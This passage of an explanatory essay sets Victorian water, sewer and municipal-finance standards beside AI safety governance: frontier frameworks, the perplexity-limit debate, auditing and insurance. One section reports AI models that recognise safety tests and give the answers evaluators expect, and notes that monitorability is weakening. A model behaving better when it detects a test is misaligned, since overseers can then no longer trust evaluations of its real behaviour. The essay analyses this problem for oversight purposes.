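Here v is the speed in metres per second and n is the roughness of the pipe, about 0.013 for ordinary clay. S is the slope, so a fall of 1 metre in 200 gives S = 0.005. R is the hydraulic radius, which is the cross-sectional area of the flowing water divided by the length of wall it touches in that cross-section. The larger R is, the less drag at the wall slows the water. In a full round pipe, R is a quarter of the diameter.

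A 6-inch pipe is 0.152 metres across, so R is 0.038. With a fall of 1 in 200:

v = (1/0.013) × 0.038^(2/3) × 0.005^(1/2) ≈ 0.62 metres a second

A fall of about 1 in 200 is therefore just enough. It lowers the pipe by half a metre in every 100 metres, so a 400-metre street needs a trench 2 metres deeper at one end than the other, unless the ground slopes too. If the inside of the pipe roughens until n is 0.015, it needs a fall of about 1 in 160.

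| Pipe diameter (inches) | Fall needed for 0.6 metres a second, running full | Flow at that speed (litres a second) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 120 | 5 |
| 6 | 1 in 210 | 11 |
| 9 | 1 in 360 | 25 |
| 12 | 1 in 530 | 44 |

The table's lower slopes for large pipes assume that each pipe is full, but a street produces the same amount of sewage whatever the size of its sewer. On a flat brick floor 3 feet wide, at the same slope, the 11 litres a second that just fill the 6-inch pipe would be only about 3 centimetres deep. The water would move at roughly 0.4 metres a second, too slowly to keep the floor clean. At a fifth of that flow neither sewer cleans itself, but the water in the pipe still moves about twice as fast as the water on the brick. Chadwick was right about this part of the quarrel, though the formula cannot predict a cracked pipe or a rag, as his critics said.

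### The Metropolis Water Act of 1852

The Metropolis Water Act, which Parliament passed while most doctors still believed in miasma, had three main requirements:

- After August 1855, companies could not take household water from the Thames below Teddington Lock, where the tide stops. The Chelsea company had an extra year.
- Companies had to filter river water before they supplied it to houses.
- They had to cover any reservoir for filtered water that lay within five miles of St Paul's Cathedral.

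These were design standards, which an inspector could check with a map and a visit to the works. The Act set no figure for how clean the water had to be, and no chemist of the time could have supplied a good one. The infected water at Broad Street might have met a limit on visible dirt or organic matter.

The filters were beds of fine sand about a metre deep over gravel, of the kind the engineer James Simpson had built for the Chelsea company in 1829. Water stood on top and sank through slowly. The sand strained out mud, as Simpson's contemporaries thought, but the gaps between the grains are many times wider than a bacterium, so straining cannot explain why the filters also stopped disease. A slimy living film that grows on the surface of the sand traps most of the bacteria the filters remove, and other organisms there eat them.

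Nobody in 1852 knew about this, and the Act worked anyway. In 1885 the chemist Percy Frankland tested London's water with Koch's new methods and found that the filters removed well over nine tenths of the bacteria. But ignorance of the mechanism did cause a problem. When a bed clogged, workmen scraped off the slime and put the filter back into use. For some days afterwards it let more bacteria through, although the water still looked clear.

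The Act was also weak on enforcement. The East London company broke it in 1866, and officials found out only after the death returns had linked deaths to its water. Parliament gave London a permanent water examiner in 1871.

### Testing cement and measuring houses

Portland cement set under water and grew very strong, which made it attractive for sewers, but British engineers had little experience using it in large public works. If the maker burned it too little or ground it too coarsely, it could be worse than older cements, and nobody could tell by looking at it.

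John Grant, who supervised the southern half of Bazalgette's system, solved this with a test. His staff moulded cement samples into small blocks, kept them in water for a week and then pulled them apart in a machine. Each block had a cross-section of 2.25 square inches at its narrowest point and at first had to bear 400 pounds, or about 178 pounds per square inch. Grant later raised the requirement to 500 pounds. The contracts also set a minimum weight per bushel, because underburned cement was light.

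The strength test was a performance standard that left kiln design to the manufacturers, and the best of them improved their cement to pass it. The test was sound even though chemists had not yet worked out why Portland cement hardens, because Grant measured strength after soaking, which was close to the property he needed in a wet tunnel.

Houses were harder to test in this way, since nobody could wait to see whether the tenants fell ill. In 1877 the Local Government Board published model by-laws for new streets and buildings. A council could adopt them, usually with changes, and they then bound every builder in its district. They were almost entirely about dimensions:

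| Part of the house or street | Rule in the model by-laws |
|---|---|
| Main streets for carriages | At least 36 feet wide |
| Open space behind a house | At least 150 square feet |
| Windows | At least a tenth of the floor area of the room |
| House drains | At least 4 inches across, with watertight joints and a proper fall |
| Openings into drains | A water trap on each, apart from those for ventilation |

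A surveyor with a tape measure could check most of this in an afternoon, and a builder could work out the cost before buying the land. The rule on traps, in the last row of the table, shows the drawback. It owed much to the fear of sewer gas, and once it was in a council's by-laws, a change in medical opinion did not remove it.

### A hundred colonies per millilitre

Koch's methods gave engineers something better to measure. To test filtered water, a technician mixed one millilitre of it with warm nutrient jelly, poured the mixture onto a plate and waited about two days. Each bacterium that could grow in the jelly produced a visible spot, or colony. After the Hamburg epidemic, Koch proposed that filtered water should contain fewer than 100 colonies per millilitre, and official German rules adopted the limit from 1894. Waterworks had to sample each filter bed separately every day.

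Almost all of the bacteria on these plates were harmless, and the count could not identify cholera. The count was a proxy, something people measure because they cannot easily measure what they care about. It worked because a filter removes harmless and dangerous bacteria in the same way, so if thousands of harmless ones were getting through, dangerous ones could too.

The limit also required a waterworks with a dirtier river to remove a larger share of the bacteria, which the 1852 Act could not do. If river water has 5,000 bacteria per millilitre, a filter that removes 98 per cent of them leaves 100, which just meets the limit. At 50,000 per millilitre, the same filter leaves 1,000, and the waterworks has to remove 99.8 per cent to comply. Both waterworks would have complied with a rule that only required filtration.

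Chance made little difference to the result. If the true level is 80, random variation pushes a count above 100 only about once in a hundred samples. The delay was a more serious weakness, because people had already drunk the water by the time the colonies appeared. The German rules therefore kept a design standard alongside the count. Water could sink through the sand no faster than 100 millimetres an hour, and the operator could check that speed at once.

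A limit on the result also left engineers free to change the method. Waterworks began to use chlorine around 1900, and Gallardo-Albarrán describes it as safer and more reliable than filtration alone. A waterworks could add chlorine and use the same plates to show that it had helped.

### The sewage standard of 1912

Sewage needed a different measure. Gallardo-Albarrán notes that the Prussian government had banned towns from pouring untreated sewage into rivers, while engineers elsewhere tried spreading it on farmland, filtering it through soil at intervals, or treating it with chemicals and bacteria. A ban on untreated sewage does not settle how much treatment is enough. Britain's law against river pollution also left that question open, and the Royal Commission on Sewage Disposal, appointed in 1898, spent years trying to answer it.

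Its eighth report, in 1912, proposed that treated sewage should contain no more than 30 milligrams of suspended solids per litre and use up no more than 20 milligrams of oxygen per litre over five days at 65 degrees Fahrenheit. This oxygen use is called biochemical oxygen demand. Bacteria use oxygen as they break down waste, so sewage with a high demand will suffocate fish and turn the river foul.

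The commission worked backwards from the river. It had found that a river usually stayed inoffensive if its oxygen demand was no higher than 4, and that a fairly clean river started at about 2. It assumed that each volume of treated sewage would mix with at least eight volumes of river water. If x is the demand of the sewage:

(x + 8 × 2) / 9 = 4, so x = 20

The same arithmetic gives a different limit when the river supplies more or less water. With only four volumes of river water, x would have to be 12. The commission proposed looser limits for towns on large rivers, and where the river supplied more than 500 volumes, it would have accepted sewage with only the coarse solids removed.

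Parliament never made these figures a general legal limit, but officials and river authorities used them for decades. The figures specified only the result, so engineers could try new ways to reach it. In 1914 Edward Ardern and William Lockett in Manchester described the activated sludge process, which blows air through sewage to supply oxygen to the bacteria in it, and towns around the world adopted it. The standard protected rivers from stench and dead fish, but sewage could meet both limits and still carry infections such as typhoid, so a waterworks downstream needed its own filters and tests.

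### Company frameworks and European rules for AI

AI developers and regulators have written many rules, but none is as clear as the limit of 100 colonies per millilitre. Several leading companies publish safety frameworks, and California requires large developers to publish one and follow it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers name in advance the capabilities that would be intolerably risky without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical backgrounds make and use biological weapons. They then test for those capabilities and use the results in decisions about development or release.

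In one kind of test, novices attempt a simulated version of a dangerous task, some with access to the model and some without, and the testers compare the two groups' success rates. Suppose 10 out of 50 succeed without the model and 15 out of 50 with it. Chance could easily explain that difference of 10 percentage points, because its standard error is about 9 points. The developers would also have to decide how large a difference is unacceptable, and they have not agreed on a figure.

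The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers similar topics. Companies can sign it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Under its chapter on safety and security, developers of the most capable models should write a framework, define levels of risk, evaluate each model and report to the AI Office. The developers propose the risk levels and the safeguards for each level.

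Two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are separately writing the European technical standards for high-risk systems such as recruitment software, not for frontier models. The standards were due in 2025, and their lateness helped delay the EU's rules for those systems. The first draft released for public comment, in October 2025, covered quality management, meaning the procedures and records a company should keep.

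| Rule | What it fixes | Kind of standard |
|---|---|---|
| Capability limits in company frameworks | The test result that triggers stronger safeguards | Performance, but each company chooses its own test and limit |
| Safeguards in company frameworks | Security, access controls and monitoring | Mostly design |
| EU code of practice | The steps a developer takes to find and reduce risks | Mostly design, applied to the company's procedures |
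| European technical standards | Mainly management, records and testing procedures | Mostly design, with some measured results |

Even the performance standard in the first row differs from the German water limit, because it measures how dangerous a model could be rather than how well its safeguards work. A model with a low score may not need much protection, while a high score leads to safeguards that need separate tests.

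Laws also have to say which models they cover, and many do this by the amount of computing used in training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that this relies on size being the main route to greater ability, while companies were turning to methods that let a model reason for longer when it answers. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but necessary, and recommend that lawmakers be able to change what is measured as well as the threshold number. They also say that a rigorous science of AI evaluation does not yet exist. The German officials of 1894 already had a working measurement and only needed to choose a limit.

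### The argument over perplexity

In late 2026 the two leading American developers argued publicly over what to measure. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as a measure that developers could share (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

Perplexity comes from the first stage of training, called pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. The measure uses the probability p that the model gave to each token that really came next, averaged over N tokens the model has not seen before:

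log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Researchers also call this number the pretraining loss. A better predictor gives the right tokens higher probabilities and gets a lower score.

Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so a limit on perplexity could work even for abilities nobody has thought to test. He expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, though he does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to pass each one until they reach a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, followed on 30 November and argued more broadly for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

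The measure has stayed useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete, as Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. It also goes out of date less easily than a limit on computing power, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computers.

One problem is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1 in 16. If the first model treats the word as one token, its loss is ln 16, or 2.77. If the second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1 in 4, its average loss is ln 4, or 1.39. The predictions are equally good, but the second score is half the first. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to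 any limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion if everyone also used the same test text.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes them.

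Loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards it for succeeding at practice tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of overall capability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first. Such indexes combine many benchmarks on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a way to do this without assuming how ability grows with time or computing power.

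Kaplan also thinks a company could easily make its model's loss look worse without weakening the model. His third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier because it may teach a model to pursue goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

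OpenAI's own figures support the first objection. They show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and was far more capable (thezvi, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Perplexity began to fall quickly again only with GPT-5.3. Measurement error may explain some of this pattern, since OpenAI used little test text and changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

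Ivanov tried to measure the gap in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 per cent as fast as it did among the best such models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the leading private models behave the same way, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. That might still be worth having, but capability would keep rising.

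The colony count remained a usable proxy because no process in a waterworks could add dangerous bacteria after the filter without changing the count. In AI development, reinforcement learning is such a process. Kaplan proposes also measuring a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on the last of these and on how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check them. Several measures are harder to game than one, but companies would still have to agree on what to do when the measures give conflicting results.

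### When a model recognises the test

A language model may behave differently when it detects a test. Cement breaks at the same load whether or not an engineer is watching. A waterworks manager might cheat by taking samples on a good day, but the bacteria do not change because they are being tested. The nearest precedent for AI is the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, when investigators revealed that the company's diesel cars could detect an official emissions test and pollute less during it. Engineers had programmed the cars to do that, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because tests differ from ordinary use in ways the model can detect.

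AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can often detect tests and may then give the answers their evaluators expect. Unrealistic data or odd responses from the model's tools can reveal the test.

A model that recognises a test will not necessarily behave differently in it. But a safety test has to allow for the possibility, and the effect could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction b of ordinary tasks, recognises a fraction r of tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one. The testers will then see:

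measured rate = (1 − r) × b

If the model recognises nine tests in ten and misbehaves once in every 100 ordinary tasks, the testers will see it misbehave only about once in every 1,000 tests. A thousand tests without misbehaviour would normally put the failure rate below 0.3 per cent under the 3/n rule, but that limit would rise to about 3 per cent if the model recognised all but 100 of them.

Developers can make tests more realistic, but more capable models may notice smaller differences between tests and real use. Developers can also monitor models in real use, much as a water examiner might take samples from kitchen taps. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a common arrangement in which one AI model reviews another's actions and written reasoning and can block a harmful step. This doesn't require a convincing test,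 but it depends on the reasoning being readable and honest. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

Design standards therefore have a larger role for AI than they had for water once bacteriology was available. The German rules limited the speed of filtration because the colony count came two days too late. The equivalent for an AI agent is a rule about which computers it can connect to, which passwords it holds, and which actions need a person's approval. An inspector can check compliance without querying the model, and the rule's protection does not depend on whether the model identifies its situation as a test.

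## Who paid for sewers, and who pays for AI safety

Councils that wanted well-laid sewers and sand filters had to pay for them years before most of the benefit arrived. They could expect little help from the national government, so they borrowed. Few towns in the late nineteenth century received national grants worth more than 5 per cent of their tax revenue, and those grants were for services such as policing, according to Chapman (2022), in *Interest Rates, Sanitation Infrastructure, and Mortality Decline in Nineteenth-Century England and Wales*.

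### How a town borrowed against its future rates

The 1848 Act had already allowed local boards to borrow on the security of the rates. Under the Act of 1875, a loan usually went through five steps:

1. The council had its engineer draw up a plan and an estimate, and voted to apply for a loan.
2. The Local Government Board sent an engineering inspector, who held a local inquiry into what the money was for and how the town would repay it.
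3. The board gave or refused loan sanction, its permission to borrow a fixed sum for a stated purpose. No loan could run for more than 60 years, and a town's total debt under the Act could not exceed two years' rateable value, meaning the official estimate of what its property would rent for.
4. The council found a lender and pledged its future rates as security.
5. Every year it collected enough in rates to pay the interest and part of the debt.

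The rates were good security for loans because they fell on buildings. If a family left town, the next family in the house would owe the same tax. If a council stopped paying, its lenders could ask magistrates to appoint a receiver to collect the money. Officials also tried to match the length of a loan to the life of the works, so people who moved to a town twenty years after it built a sewer still helped to pay for it.

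### What a £10,000 sewer cost

If a town repays a loan in equal yearly amounts, each payment is:

A = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here P is the sum borrowed, r the interest rate and n the number of years. In 1887 a tenth of the towns that Chapman studied paid 3.5 per cent or less on their debts, and a tenth paid 4.7 per cent or more. The last column of this table assumes a town with a rateable value of £20,000, where a rate of a penny in the pound raised about £83.

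| Interest rate | Yearly payment on £10,000 over 30 years | Total paid | Rate needed, in pence per pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% (cheap) | £544 | £16,300 | 6.5 |
| 3.9% (median town) | £571 | £17,100 | 6.9 |
| 4.7% (dear) | £628 | £18,900 | 7.5 |

A household whose home was rated at £10 would pay about 5s 5d a year in the cheaper town and 6s 3d in the more expensive one. Without a loan, the town would have needed a rate of ten shillings in the pound for a year, so the same household would have owed £5 at once.

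The interest rate also affected how much a town could build. If ratepayers would accept at most £544 a year, their council could borrow £10,000 for a sewer at 3.5 per cent, but only about £8,650 at 4.7 per cent.

### Which ratepayers paid, and why many objected

Occupiers paid the general rate in proportion to the value of their property. Occupiers of farmland, railways and canals paid on only a quarter of the value. For cheap houses and houses let by the week, a council could charge the landlord instead, at a discount, and he would try to recover the money through the rent. The council charged separately for work on a single property, such as a house drain. It could spread this charge over as many as 30 years, and a tenant who paid it could usually deduct three quarters of it from the rent.

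Daunton explains that London's old sewer commissions had charged only houses connected to a sewer, as if their occupiers were customers buying a service. This system was worse because a household could avoid the charge by keeping its cesspool, even if the cesspool leaked into a neighbour's well. The sewage rate of 1858 ended this by charging everyone.

Many ratepayers had sound financial reasons to object to sanitary works. A shopkeeper might occupy a large building but earn little from it, so his rates were high relative to his income. A slum landlord paid for drains that mainly benefited his tenants, and he could raise the rent only if they could afford to pay more. Someone who already had a private well and a good drain gained less than the people in the courts behind his house. Under the 1848 Act, large owners had more votes in local board elections, up to six as owners and six more as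 occupiers.

Economists disagree about how giving poorer people the vote affected town spending. Gallardo-Albarrán describes a study of 55 towns, which found that widening the franchise at first reduced spending, because the new middle-class voters bore much of the property tax. A later study by Chapman, using yearly data on 150 towns, found the opposite. Spending rose as the middle classes gained votes and fell when poorer voters, who could least afford higher property taxes, joined them. Gallardo-Albarrán finds the later study more convincing, partly because the earlier result depended mostly on large towns.

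Poor towns also had less property to tax. The median town had only about half as much rateable property per head as a town near the top of the range. Chapman found that towns with less rateable property invested less, and neither a legal duty nor a wider franchise increased their tax base.

### Who lent the money

In 1874 Parliament collected figures on 373 urban districts that were not town councils, most of them small places with an average of about 7,500 people. They had borrowed £5.9 million. Harris and Hinde, in *Sanitary Investment and the Decline of Urban Mortality in England and Wales*, break this down by lender:

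| Lender | Share of the money lent |
|---|---|
| Insurance companies | 38.9% |
| Private individuals | 38.3% |
| Public Works Loan Board | 16.5% |
| Benefit societies | 3.2% |
| Others | 3.1% |

The Public Works Loan Board, a state lender that Parliament had set up in 1817, had a larger share of new lending than the table suggests. Chapman reports that it financed almost half of what local boards spent on water and sewers between 1872 and 1876. In the districts with more than 20,000 people, insurers had provided half the money. Life insurers hold premiums for decades before they pay claims, so a long loan with safe interest suited them regardless of what the town built.

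Harris and Hinde also added up the loans that the Local Government Board approved for towns outside London. Their third column leaves out loans for purposes such as gasworks, electric lighting and town halls.

| Years | All loans sanctioned (£ million) | Water, sewers, streets, housing and hospitals (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1871–74 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| 1875–79 | 14.3 | 10.6 |
| 1880–84 | 11.4 | 9.2 |
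| 1885–89 | 10.9 | 7.5 |
| 1890–94 | 18.7 | 11.7 |
| 1895–99 | 25.3 | 16.9 |
| 1900–04 | 34.9 | 24.0 |
| 1905–09 | 21.4 | 16.5 |
| 1910–14 | 18.6 | 16.3 |

The loans in the table total £160 million. Parliament approved another £158 million through local Acts between 1876 and 1914. Water made up about 41 per cent of the local Act loans but 9 per cent of those in the table, so historians who counted only the board's loans missed most of the borrowing for waterworks. By comparison, the Public Works Loan Board lent less than £4 million for water, drainage, housing and similar purposes from 1817 to 1870.

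These figures measure permission to borrow, not pipes laid. In 1879 the Local Government Board sanctioned a loan for Tunstall, in Staffordshire, under a local Act of 1847.

### Chapman's test of whether cheap loans built sewers

By 1885, ten years after Parliament had made sewers a duty, only 64 per cent of towns had any debt for sewers and 40 per cent had any for waterworks. Towns' new borrowing then rose from £4 million in 1887 to £18 million in 1903, while the median town's interest rate fell by about 0.6 percentage points. The rate fell partly because of the Barings crisis of 1890, when a London bank nearly collapsed over its South American business and investors looked for safer investments at home.

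Chapman tested whether cheaper borrowing had caused the building. He used the yearly accounts of 848 towns, which held 92 per cent of the urban population outside London, and calculated each town's interest rate each year by dividing the interest it paid by its average debt. He compared each town with itself over time, allowing for national trends and changes in its tax base, population and other income. Towns invested more when their interest rates were lower. A fall of about 0.7 percentage points was associated with a rise of just over a quarter of a standard deviation in yearly investment.

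Chapman found no link between interest rates and everyday sanitary spending, which towns paid for out of taxes. If the pattern arose because towns keen on sanitation were also good at finding cheap loans, this spending should also have been higher where interest was low.

Cause could also run the other way, because a town that borrowed heavily might have to pay more interest. To deal with this, Chapman used an instrumental variable, something that changes the suspected cause but should affect the outcome in no other way. His instrument was old debt to the Public Works Loan Board. Towns with such debt found it harder to switch to cheaper private loans, because the Treasury restricted early repayment and private lenders feared that the state would claim its money first if a town defaulted. The method had three steps:

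1. He recorded what share of each town's debt in 1882 it owed to the board, and whether it borrowed from the board again between 1882 and 1886.
2. He used these facts to predict how far the town's interest rate would fall between 1887 and 1903. A town that owed all its debt to the board saw a fall about a third of a point smaller than a town that owed it nothing.
3. He compared the predicted falls with how much each town invested.

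Results from 641 towns imply that the fall in interest rates explains about 40 per cent of the median town's investment. It explains only 13 per cent of all the money invested, because the largest cities had built a great deal before 1887. Smaller towns depended on it more, and in those with fewer than 10,000 people it accounts for 22 per cent of the sanitary debt outstanding in 1903.

The method works only if old state loans had no other connection with later building. They might have had one, since small and poor towns relied on the board most. Chapman allowed for town size, tax base and earlier debt, and found similar results using only towns with fewer than 10,000 people. This makes the assumption reasonable, though no test can fully prove it.

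Gallardo-Albarrán's evidence on deaths is weaker. He compared infant mortality in 1881–86 with 1904–11, using July to September, when infections from bad water were most common. A simple comparison suggests that the investment cut infant mortality by about 5 per cent in the median town. The instrumental method gives 20 per cent, which may be closer to the truth because towns with many infant deaths tended to build more, hiding some of the benefit in the simple comparison. But the larger estimate is imprecise, and it is not statistically significant with the fullest set of controls. The death figures also cover registration areas that did not exactly match the towns. Gallardo-Albarrán describes the result as 20 per cent of the decline in infant mortality, much less than the effect Chapman reports.

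### How the Treasury slowed the building

The Treasury worried about the growth of local debt. Until 1879 the Public Works Loan Board lent to towns at 3.5 per cent, which was less than even large towns paid elsewhere. That year the Treasury raised the rate on longer loans to as much as 4.25 per cent and set a limit of £100,000. In 1884 a royal commission recommended lending at 3.125 per cent, slightly above the government's own rate of 3 per cent, but the Treasury did not cut its rates close to that level until 1897. By then the government's own rate had fallen to 2.3 per cent.

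Towns responded quickly to changes in the interest rate. More than 100 of the towns in Chapman's study borrowed from the board in 1882, but only 21 did in 1897. So many repaid their loans early that the Treasury began charging them extra for it in 1895. After the Treasury cut the rate, 164 towns borrowed in 1899 and 230 in 1904.

The rules on private borrowing also favoured big cities. An ordinary loan under the Public Health Acts was a mortgage that the lender could not sell on an organised market and the town could not replace with a new one at a lower rate. Stock, the Victorian name for bonds, had neither drawback, but until 1890 a town needed a local Act to issue it, and small towns could seldom afford one.

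Chapman concludes that Parliament could have brought much of the building forward by lending more cheaply or relaxing these rules. He also credits Parliament with helping towns borrow. The board lent to towns that private lenders might have refused, and compulsory audits and inspections reassured investors that councils would spend the money properly. The Treasury had reason to be cautious, since a town that borrowed too much would leave its ratepayers with the debt. But it applied much the same caution to loans for works that the law already required.

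### Why towns bought their water companies

Many towns borrowed to buy existing waterworks. Daunton puts the publicly owned share of English waterworks at just under 40 per cent before 1860 and 62 per cent in 1910. Laying two sets of pipes in one street is wasteful, so most households had only one possible supplier. In 1851 the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that because a monopoly was unavoidable, private ownership gave customers no freedom.

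Manchester was an early case. In 1846 fewer than a quarter of its houses had their own piped water, and nearly half relied on wells and streams that cesspits had often polluted. The council took over the water company in 1851 and piped in water from the Peak District, though at first mainly to middle-class streets. Its aqueduct from Thirlmere, in the Lake District, opened in 1894. A private company would have struggled to wait that long for a return, but a council could borrow cheaply against its rates.

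Other purchases had less to do with health. Wakefield's water company drew its water two miles below the town's sewage outfall. It proposed switching to clean wells, but the wool manufacturers objected because well water was too hard for their processes. The town bought the company in 1876–77 to block the plan and promised soft, clean water from the Pennines instead. Once it owned the works, it was reluctant to pay for them.

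According to Gallardo-Albarrán, private water companies in the United States were much more likely than public ones to have installed filters by 1899. Public ownership let a town borrow more cheaply and control prices, but the council still had to decide to spend the money on safer water.

### American fire insurers

Fire insurers in the United States gave towns another reason to build waterworks. Gallardo-Albarrán reports that insurers charged higher premiums in towns without them, because firefighters there had less water. Suppose the buildings in a town were insured for $2 million, and hydrants would cut the average premium from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent. Owners would save $4,000 a year in total, enough to cover the yearly payments on a 30-year loan of about $69,000 at 4 per cent. The saving would go to the same property owners who might otherwise oppose a local property tax to fund the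 waterworks.

This worked because insurers could count fires and check whether a town had hydrants. But their premiums covered the risk of fire, not typhoid. A waterworks that pumped unfiltered river water at high pressure deserved the lower premium, even though it could spread disease to every house it served. Hamburg began planning its waterworks after a great fire in 1842 and was still supplying unfiltered water half a century later.

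### Who pays to test AI models

Three groups pay for AI safety work as of December 2026, and each source of money has a weakness that Victorian towns would have recognised:

| Who pays | What the money buys | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Their own evaluations and safety research, and the outside auditors they promised under the White House accord | The company under examination chooses and pays the examiner |
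| Taxpayers | The UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the EU AI Office | Governments can cut or redirect the budget |
| Donors | Non-profit testers and much independent research | Grants last a few years and depend on a small number of donors |

The British government gave the team that became its AI Safety Institute an initial £100 million in 2023. In the same year the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and several foundations set up a research fund of just over $10 million. METR, an American non-profit that tests how well AI models can work without human help, has relied on donations. It said it did not take payment from developers for its evaluations, although it did accept free access to models and computing.

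Competition among auditors could make the first weakness worse. A careful audit takes longer and costs more, so a developer can save money by choosing a superficial one. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) makes this argument and calls for rules under the accord so that careful auditors do not lose business to those that cut corners. The auditor who wrote it has an obvious interest in such rules, as Desai does, but nothing in the accord prevents careful auditors from losing business this way. Desai adds that audits could become so expensive that smaller developers go without. A flat fee of $1 million would hardly matter to the largest companies but could ruin a start-up, much as a new sewer cost a small town more per head than a city.

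### What insurers cover and exclude

Fire insurers charged more for a danger they understood, but many business insurers are now refusing to cover AI at all. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 records of such exclusions in force by August. No state-licensed and supervised insurer offered a product to replace the lost cover. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) also describes insurers preparing to exclude AI more widely.

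The exclusions affect businesses that use AI as well as those that build it. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) found them spreading through general liability policies, which cover injury and damage to others, and professional policies, which cover bad advice and mistakes. Most clients had not checked their policies. Many other policies do not mention AI, and *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) warns that this could lead to disputes over claims.

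Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP wants to sell insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, thinks insurers are removing AI cover from policies faster than they are adding it. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) also reports her figure that standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92 per cent of AI incidents. If that is right, insurers cannot simply reuse their hacking checklists. They would need an AI equivalent of the hydrant, a safeguard they can inspect and that reliably reduces claims.

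Insurers also worry that many customers could claim at once. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1 per cent chance of losing $100,000 this year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims, or $10 million, and will very rarely pay more than $13 million. If the firms all use the same model and any losses would come from a fault they share, the insurer can expect to pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is still $10 million a year, but only a very large insurer could survive the bad year. Fire insurers faced a milder version of this problem, and the Chicago fire of 1871 bankrupted dozens of them.

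Some specialists do offer cover, including AIUC, a start-up that sells insurance for AI agents alongside a safety standard. According to Desai, AIUC's new joint scheme with the American accountants' institute combines an ordinary audit of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. This is the closest current equivalent to the fire insurers' discount, although it is meant for everyday business losses rather than the catastrophes that worry many AI researchers.

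### Fees, levies and compulsory insurance

One way to separate auditors from the companies they examine is to pay them from a common fund. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a test of this in Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported illegal emissions as legal. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

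The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much the source of the money mattered on its own. Smoke is also much easier to measure than the safety of an AI model, which few people are qualified to assess. Even so, the experiment is stronger evidence than anything available on AI auditing, and it supports having someone other than the developer choose the auditor.

A levy could also pay for public testing. If an institute cost £100 million a year and the developers it covered had annual sales of £50 billion, a levy of 0.2 per cent of sales would be enough. The European Union already charges the largest online platforms up to 0.05 per cent of their worldwide net income to fund their supervision. Meta objected that a company reporting a loss pays nothing, however much supervision it needs. The same flaw would be serious in AI, where fast-growing developers can lose money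 for years, so a levy on sales or computing would work better than one on profit.

Critics of such fees say a regulator can come to depend on the industry it regulates. American drug companies have helped pay for the review of their medicines since 1992, and some doctors think this has made the regulator too eager to approve them. A government can reduce this danger by fixing the levy in law, so that a developer pays the same whether its results are good or bad. Developers would probably pass the cost on to customers, but at 0.2 per cent the effect on prices would be tiny, and customers benefit from safer models.

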